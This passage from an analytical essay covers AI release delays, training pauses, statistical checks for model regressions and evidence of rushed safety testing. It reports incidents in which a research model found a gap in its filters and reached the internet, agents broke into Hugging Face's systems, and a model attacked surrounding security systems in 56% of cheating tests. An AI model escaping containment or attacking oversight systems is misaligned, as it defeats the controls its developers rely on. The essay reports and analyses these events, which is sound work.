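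Patel's rule could also add to release pressure. Suppose each week that Larch holds back Larch 4 also delays Larch 5, which costs another $5 million. The cost of delay in the earlier example then rises from $6 million to $11 million a week, and Larch's best wait falls from three weeks to two, even without a rival. The rule would therefore work best alongside release gates that the developer can't lower to start the clock sooner.

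### Delays before a release

Developers can also point to times when they waited. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its open-weight model. Such a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are published so that anyone can download and run it. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and Altman stressed that it could not take the weights back after release. This made waiting unusually valuable, because OpenAI couldn't respond to a fault by withdrawing the model, the way it did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI released the model that August as gpt-oss.

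OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is stronger evidence, because Astra was a flagship product in a close race. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. The company promised more testing and security before any release and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

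OpenAI wrote on September 1 that Astra met the critical threshold and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. To check whether the model would cheat, the company had given it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results compare two models, so they don't show how much the delay improved Astra. OpenAI credited the better behaviour to several long-running projects, some going back to pretraining.

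The length of the delay is also unclear. Just under four weeks passed between the first announcement and the system card, but OpenAI had not announced a release date that outsiders could compare with the actual one.

### Pauses in training

A pause in training is different from a delayed release. During the pause, the developer can keep selling its current models and launch new ones it has already trained. The next model may arrive later, but the developer can make up the time by shortening later stages.

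Part of OpenAI's slowdown in August was a pause of this kind. During a cybersecurity test in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller training runs and tests continued. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of this work was on Astra, so here the training pause and the delayed release overlapped.

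The next pause followed another escape. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the training run that had led to the escape and planned a new one.

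KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1, 11 days after the escape, without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several new vulnerabilities that October. The pause led to real changes, but OpenAI launched Astra and two other models in the same month, so its product releases didn't stop with its training.

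Anthropic delayed its next model at the earliest stage of development. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

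The delay's effect on release is especially hard to predict because months of work separate the start of pretraining from a launch. If Anthropic keeps its original launch date, the delay could even leave less time for post-training and testing.

### How much the delays prove

These cases refute the strongest version of the critics' argument, that competition makes waiting impossible. Developers in a close race have slowed down, and have sometimes given up a lot to do so. The cases don't show how often developers wait when they should.

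Companies choose which delays to announce, and they have little reason to announce that they hurried. A developer might delay three of its 20 releases for safety reasons and publicise all three delays, but rush five other releases and tell nobody. Outsiders would see the same three delays if it had rushed none.

All four delays were also about safety, according to the companies, and none was a response to weak performance such as poor coding or unreliable answers. (GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, is a separate case.) But developers may well delay disappointing products more often than this suggests, because a company that hasn't announced a launch date can postpone a weak model quietly and gains nothing by telling customers that the model is weak.

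Outsiders also have to take the stated reasons partly on trust. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) lists other possible explanations for that summer's slowdowns: shutting out competitors, cutting spending before going public, or running out of computing capacity. A company gives up much less by pausing if it had no spare computers to train on anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on post-training as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false.

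OpenAI's training pauses are easier to believe because they followed real security failures, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence that the company would stop before something went wrong. OpenAI slowed Astra over a danger it could not yet confirm, which is better evidence of that. Anthropic's postponement would be the clearest example of precaution, but it is the hardest to check from outside.

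A developer's record can be mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that ad hoc decisions to slow down were not enough.

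Finally, a developer can wait on one danger while hurrying on everything else. OpenAI held Astra back until it considered the cyber safeguards strong enough, then launched it knowing they would interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI may have been in a hurry to ship, or it may have needed real users to find out which interruptions were unnecessary, as the argument for early release would suggest.

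## Whether a reported regression is real

Before asking whether rushing the release made a new model worse, an outsider has to check that it really is worse. Some apparent regressions come from chance, the test or the software around the model.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose Larch 3 answered 400 of 500 test questions correctly (80%) and Larch 4 answered 385 (77%). Each score is only an estimate of the model's ability, because another 500 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result.

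The standard error measures this uncertainty. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.8 percentage points for Larch 3 and 1.9 for Larch 4. If the two scores come from separate samples, the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.9²), about 2.6 points. Dividing the three-point gap by 2.6 gives a *z* of about 1.2. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when *z* reaches 1.96, because two equally good models would differ by that much or more only 5% of the time. They would differ by three points or more about a quarter of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence that Larch 4 is worse.

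But both models answered the same questions, and comparing only their totals throws that information away. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing the answers question by question:

| | Larch 4 right | Larch 4 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 3 right | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Larch 3 wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

The two models did equally well on 435 questions, so only the other 65 help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each would do better on about half of those 65, as with coin tosses, and the two counts would typically differ by about √65, or 8. They actually differ by 15, which gives a *z* of about 1.9. Pairing the results by question helps because mostly the same questions are hard for both models, so an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap.

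The result still falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a gain of 0.1, so it would be a mistake to announce either that there was a regression or that there wasn't. At this rate of changed answers, a test needs about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point fall.

Testers can also ask each question several times and average the results, which removes some of the noise that arises because a model may answer the same question differently on each run. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance (the square of the standard error). More repeats can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from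 the choice of questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a real example, also with 500 tasks. It uses the programming test SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. When the scores were treated as separate samples, the difference between them was meaningless. Pairing the scores gave a *z* of 1.7, and averaging the results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

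Outsiders often have only the published averages, so they can't pair the models' individual answers. They can instead use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many tests, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's score. For Larch that is about 1.8 points, which gives a *z* of about 1.7. This is a reasonable first check, but it can't replace pairing the answers.

These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. One mathematics test that Miller examined has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems that each appear in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Allowing for this dependence nearly doubled the standard error on that test, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

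### Newly wrong answers

Researchers use the term *negative flips* for questions like the 40 that Larch 3 got right and Larch 4 gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, measures them as a share of all questions, which would be 8% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 10%.

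An average can hide many negative flips. If Larch 4 had gained 40 right answers as well as losing 40, both models would score 80%, but a customer who relied on the lost answers would find the new model much worse. Some flips are on easy questions. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, the open-weight model Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered the howler monkey. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains, so a modest upgrade may be riskier for existing customers than a big one.

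A single flip doesn't prove that anything changed. If each model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, one run of each will show a negative flip a quarter of the time.

To separate real changes from this noise, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the answers between models, this method found no false changes. They also cite an earlier study of small open-weight models, in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

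Xu and Wu compared each pair of models on three tests, and all nine comparisons contained both real gains and real losses. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics, but did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. Sol averaged 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5, doing worse on 15% of the questions and better on 9%. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models found neither very easy nor nearly impossible, so easier work would probably show less change. The mathematics test also had only 100 questions. Repeating them 50 times gives convincing evidence about those questions, but weaker evidence about olympiad mathematics in general.

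"The new model is worse" is an ambiguous complaint, because a model can regress on a customer's particular task even when the developer is right that it improved on average.

### How often scores fall by chance

Developers now report dozens of test results with a new model. Suppose Larch 4 is as good as Larch 3, and Larch compares them on 40 independent benchmarks. At the usual threshold, each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall and the same chance of a significant rise. On average, one of the 40 will show a significant fall, and the chance of at least one is 64%. A critic who cites only such a result can make Larch 4 look worse than Larch 3.

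One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the permitted 5% error rate among 40 tests raises the required *z* from 1.96 to about 3.2. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

A stricter threshold also makes real regressions easier to miss. It is often better to follow up on a suspicious fall in score by testing both models again on fresh questions. If the first fall was due to chance, the second test has only a 2.5% chance of showing another significant fall.

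### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its release that March. Some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save computing costs, which the company denied. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March version with one from June and reported much lower performance on several tasks, which many readers took as proof that the model had got worse.

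The study's most striking result came from asking GPT-4 whether a number was prime, but all 500 numbers in the study's first version were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was really checking, and the June version's usual answer was wrong for every number in the original test.

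Narayanan and Kapoor argued that critics had confused capability with behaviour. Capabilities come mainly from pretraining, which developers don't repeat for every update, whereas post-training can bring out a capability or suppress it. They thought the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference from the result of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had used only numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could identify many of these by working through the steps, as it did when it rejected 16,450 for being even. The June version answered without working through the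 steps, despite being told to. It got 499 of the 500 composites right, but only 12 of the 500 primes.

A similar argument arose over code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. The code had apparently improved, but with only 50 problems, the rise falls just short of statistical significance when the scores are treated as separate samples.

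Formatting can also create false progress. On a test that required looking up several facts, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but gave it in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read.

James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. That October, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same abilities. I think they were right that the study didn't show a loss of ability. But as they also said, a loss of behaviour is still a regression, and a customer whose software stopped working had a real problem.

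Xu and Wu later found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on a test of following precise instructions when marking was strict. When the marking allowed for differences in surface formatting, the gap was 0.04 points. Almost all of the drop came from small formatting errors that a person might never notice but that could break a program reading the answers.

### Harnesses and reasoning settings

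A model's score also depends on the harness, and changing the harness can shift the score by far more than most regressions do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with an especially powerful harness, and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. If someone tested a model with the powerful harness and an equally good successor with the standard one, the successor would appear to be 37 points worse.

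Developers often change the harness and the model together. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also gave Codex, its coding agent, a new way to keep notes during long tasks. Comparing Astra in the new Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol in the old one therefore measures both changes, and the new harness would probably make Astra look better. OpenAI also warned that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with Astra's, because it changes its tests and graders and may have updated the older models.

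Most current models let the user choose how long the model reasons before answering. More reasoning usually improves the answer but costs more and takes longer. A comparison at the default settings may suit an ordinary customer, but if the developer has lowered the default amount of reasoning, it can't show whether the new model is less able than the old one.

Reasoning settings can also hide a real regression. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this regression deliberately in a small model, so the result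 is little evidence of how often it happens in commercial updates. It does show why a tester who finds no safety regression at one reasoning setting should try another.

### When a different model answers

Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had an unusual problem in 2026 because some of the answers they received came from a different model. Anthropic had put filters in front of Fable 5 to detect questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The API, which lets customers' software use a model directly, refused them unless the tester had chosen to retry them on Opus 4.8.

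*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how much the model's score on one test depended on how refusals were counted. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which put it in second place. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 56% and ranked 94th. Its overall score on Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects.

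On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the switch to Opus 4.8 could happen partway through a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. A tester who didn't search the logs would have attributed both results to Fable 5. The organisation behind ARC-AGI declined to run its verified tests because it wanted to protect its secret questions, and Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

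The 56% is a bad measure of how much science Fable 5 knew, though it is a fairly good measure of what a customer would get by sending it those questions without a fallback, and for that customer the loss was real. Neither figure is a mistake, but a comparison with an older model is misleading unless the tester counts refusals and substituted answers the same way for both models. Even a fair comparison may become outdated, because Anthropic can adjust its filters at any time.

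### Scores that changed after publication

A developer may also revise the figures that outsiders rely on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, with later versions:

| Test and model | First version | Later that afternoon | By the evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
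| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

If OpenAI's next model had hallucinated 3% of the time on the same test, it would have looked like an improvement over the 4.2% figure but a regression from the 2% figure.

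OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured a competitor, including higher scores for two Claude models on a health test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates, because test settings often change in the last days before a launch. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that developers can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They also complained that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which outsiders need to calculate a standard error.

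The archived pages don't show whether OpenAI was correcting mistakes or looking for flattering results. Reporting the best result can mislead even when every run is genuine. OpenAI's announcement gave each model's highest score at any reasoning effort. Suppose a developer tests a model at five equally good settings, and chance moves each score by about a point. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. If an outsider then tests an equally good successor only once, the successor will tend to look slightly worse.

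### Complaints that a model got worse after launch

Users often say that a developer has quietly weakened a model they liked at launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. People also give a model harder work once they trust it.

Chance alone will convince some users that a model has gotten worse. If a million people each retry ten prompts that used to work, and an unchanged model fails each prompt 2% of the time, about 860 of them will see at least three failures. If they all post about it, their complaints will look like evidence of a regression.

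But some complaints turn out to be right. In September 2025, Anthropic described three bugs that had intermittently made Claude's responses worse. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex that autumn, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. More sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and results got worse with each summary. A bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, but in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the change was in how people used Codex, since they had connected it to more outside tools.

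The decline of Claude Code in early 2026 is the clearest case. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, described weeks of user backlash. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7 and called it "the wrong tradeoff".
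- On March 26, it tried to save users money by clearing the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail, and to write even less between steps. This made its coding worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

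At least one of these faults was therefore present on all but about six days between March 4 and April 20. They affected different users at different times, which made the decline look random. The API was unaffected, so an outsider who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

Willison (2026), who had been sceptical in 2023, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems but that "the models themselves were not to blame". In most cases the product got worse while the models stayed the same, which is not strictly a regression between models. But the third change arrived on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared Opus 4.7 that week with their memory of Opus 4.6 could easily have blamed the new model for a fault in Claude Code's instructions.

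Anthropic's tests and staff didn't reproduce the problems at first. Some employees were using a different build of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug. Several weeks of tests had also found no harm from the new instruction. Anthropic then removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't give that test's size or margin of error, and one drop among many tests can occur by chance. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in both models, and it also matched users' reports.

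A developer's statement that it can't reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist, especially if its staff use different software from its customers. Many complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show whether the cause is the model, the product or the users' expectations.

### What an outsider needs

To call a new model a regression, an outsider needs to test it and the older model on the same questions, with the same harness and scoring and comparable reasoning settings. The tester should record each model's exact version and check the logs for refusals and substituted answers. If the complaint is about an app, the tester has to use the app as well as the API.

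Checking a reported regression also requires access to the old model. Developers retire old versions, sometimes after only a few months, and a published score is a poor substitute for running the model. Before they have to switch, customers who depend on a model can save its answers to their own test questions, along with the settings they used, for comparison with the new model.

Xu and Wu tested the GPT models over about two weeks, finishing each one before starting the next. If OpenAI had changed its serving software during that time, the effect could have looked like a difference between models. Alternating between the old and new models during testing avoids most of this problem.

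The tester should also compare the old model with itself, which Kaplan calls a null test. Any difference between two batches of answers from an unchanged model is noise, so the test shows how much noise to expect when comparing the old model with the new one. Chen and colleagues did a version of this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's cheaper predecessor. When they gave the same version an opinion survey twice, between 2.8% and 7% of the answers changed. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, clearly more than noise would explain.

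Finally, the outsider should say how many tests were run and how small a loss they could have detected. A 500-question test like Larch's has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 4.5 points, so it could easily miss a two-point regression.

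## Whether pressure moved the date or shortened the testing

A developer can rush a model that turns out to be better than the one it replaces. To tell whether a release was rushed, an outsider needs to know which date the developer first planned, why that date changed, and how long the testers had. Companies rarely publish these details. Most of what is public concerns OpenAI, but that doesn't mean its rivals hurry less.

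### GPT-5.2 and the code red

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025 and built it into many of its products on the first day. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), drawing on reporting by The Information, says he wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and postponed other projects, including advertising. He also promised that a new reasoning model, which had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, would come out the following week. In *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025), a source separately described the memo as calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

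Later that week, The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* identified the model as GPT-5.2. People familiar with OpenAI's plans said that the model was ready, and that OpenAI had meant to launch it later in December but moved the release forward because of pressure from competitors. The new target was December 9. OpenAI did not reply to The Verge in time for publication.

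GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, two days after the reported target and 29 days after GPT-5.1. Bellan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* that some employees had reportedly asked for a later release so that OpenAI could improve the model.

OpenAI's executives gave a different account. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the code red "helps with the release" but was not the reason for launching that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also quotes her as saying that OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months". Executives added that business customers, including Notion and Box, had been testing the model for "several weeks". In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said the company works on several models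 at once. Executives also told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3.

Most of these claims are compatible. OpenAI could have spent months on GPT-5.2, sent it to customers in November and planned to launch it on, say, December 18. It could then have moved the launch up a week even though some staff wanted that week for improvements. Those staff could still have agreed that the model was "ready", since another week can improve even a finished model.

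The real conflict is over why GPT-5.2 came out that week. Simo literally denied only that the code red had set the date, and she may well have been right. The memo already promised a model for the following week, so Altman had probably settled the timing before he sent it. But he could have chosen that timing because of Gemini 3. If the executives meant only that OpenAI had not built GPT-5.2 in answer to Gemini 3, they were almost certainly correct, because three weeks is too little time to build a frontier model. If they meant that Gemini 3 had no effect on the launch date, either they or The Verge's sources were wrong.

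The customer tests don't settle this. If "several weeks" means at least three, customers had a version of GPT-5.2 by November 20, 11 days before the memo but about when Gemini 3 came out. Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. That is plausible, but the customers may have tested an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released.

OpenAI probably did bring the date forward, by at most 20 days if the original plan was for December. That would make GPT-5.2 a rushed release. The evidence that OpenAI cut any work is much weaker. Bellan relays the employees' request secondhand, without saying how many made it or what they wanted to fix, and none of these reports names a test that OpenAI skipped. By OpenAI's count, the Thinking version's answers contained 38% fewer errors than its predecessor's. A few more weeks might have improved the model further, but there is little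 evidence that the rush left users worse off than they were with GPT-5.1.

At the same launch, OpenAI also postponed another product, the "adult mode" it had promised for December, to the first quarter of 2026 because it was still working on distinguishing teenagers from adults.

The code red probably influenced later models more than it influenced GPT-5.2, which launched ten days into the eight-week period it covered. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that side projects such as the video generator Sora were to be paused for those eight weeks. Altman also told staff to make "better use of user signals". These include one-click feedback of the kind that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, although he reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst of that problem. Competition can therefore change what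 a developer trains its models to do as well as when it releases them.

However, a code red does not prove that a launch was an emergency. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several before as a way to focus on one goal. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a Fortune conference (2025) that much of this one was about how quickly the models were improving.

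### One week of tests for GPT-4o

There is better evidence of shortened testing from the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the sycophantic update. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. In a Washington Post article that July, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

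OpenAI completed the evaluations in one week. A representative of its preparedness team, who spoke on condition of anonymity, confirmed this and said a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. She said the company would allow more time in future.

The team had prepared for the short week. It held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests showed anything alarming.

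This fallback weakens the charge that OpenAI would have launched regardless of what the tests found, because a bad result would not have forced the company to choose between its launch date and its safety policy. But it would have helped only with dangers that the earlier version didn't have, and only if the preparedness team recognised them in time. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

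The single week was also only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to various snapshots of the model between early March and late June. They worked for about two months before the launch, partly on unfinished versions, and for more than a month after it. OpenAI published the card on August 8, nearly three months after it released GPT-4o to the public.

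### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the comparison as six months of testing for GPT-4, released in 2023, and just days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

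The six months and the few days may not measure the same thing. A developer's total testing time includes work on early checkpoints, whereas an individual tester may see only the last version. If Larch tests Larch 4 for ten weeks but gives an outside expert access only in the final week, Larch can accurately report ten weeks of testing and the expert can accurately report one.

One of two more specific complaints was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Repeating a sample of the tests on the released model would check that with little extra work.

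The other complaint concerned fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on specialised material to learn how much it could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. This requires custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on the earlier o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such tests, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

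OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, later that month. The company did complete its formal process. According to the models' system card, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and placed both models below the "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks.

A short test of dangerous abilities tends to make a model look safer than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested o3 and o4-mini before release. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR says it tested "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. Testers get it to solve 42% in three days, but would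 have reached 55% with three weeks to improve their tools. The developer can then release the model without the safeguards that the longer test would have required. This is one argument for rules that guarantee outside testers a minimum period of access.

METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough to manage its risks, however long the testers have.

### When automation makes up for lost time

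OpenAI also defended the shorter testing of o3 by pointing to automation. Faster testing can be just as good. Suppose Larch checks 20,000 test conversations for harmful answers, and a person needs three minutes to read each one. That is 1,000 hours of work, or about two and a half weeks for ten reviewers. If another model grades the conversations overnight and the reviewers check 500 of its decisions, they finish the next morning. Larch loses nothing if the grader is as accurate as the reviewers, and it can use the saved time to test more behaviours.

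Preparation also shortens the final stage. A team can write tests, book experts and find bugs in its software while the model is still in training, as OpenAI's team partly did for GPT-4o.

Automation helps less with work that depends on people. Experts need time to learn a model's weaknesses, and trials that measure how much a model helps novices require novices to attempt the task. OpenAI's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about fine-tuning, because faster grading can't make up for a test that the company hasn't run.

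To show that automation has not weakened its testing, a developer would have to publish what it tested before and after the change, including any tests it dropped, and show how many faults the automated process misses. Reading a sample of the conversations that the grader passed is not enough if the faults are rare. Suppose 200 of Larch's 20,000 conversations are harmful and the grader catches 180 of them. The other 20 are among more than 19,800 that passed. If reviewers read 500 of these at random, they have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 20, and may wrongly conclude that the grader misses nothing.

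A better check is to plant faults. Larch could train 20 versions of its model, each with a different known fault, and put all of them through both the old process and the new one. If the old process found 17 of the faults and the new one found only nine, Larch would know that its faster process was worse at finding faults. Similar results would support OpenAI's kind of defence, at least for faults like the planted ones. Customers' experience can also show a decline, but more slowly. If faults that the old process used to catch start appearing after launch, the new one is probably worse.

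### Written admissions

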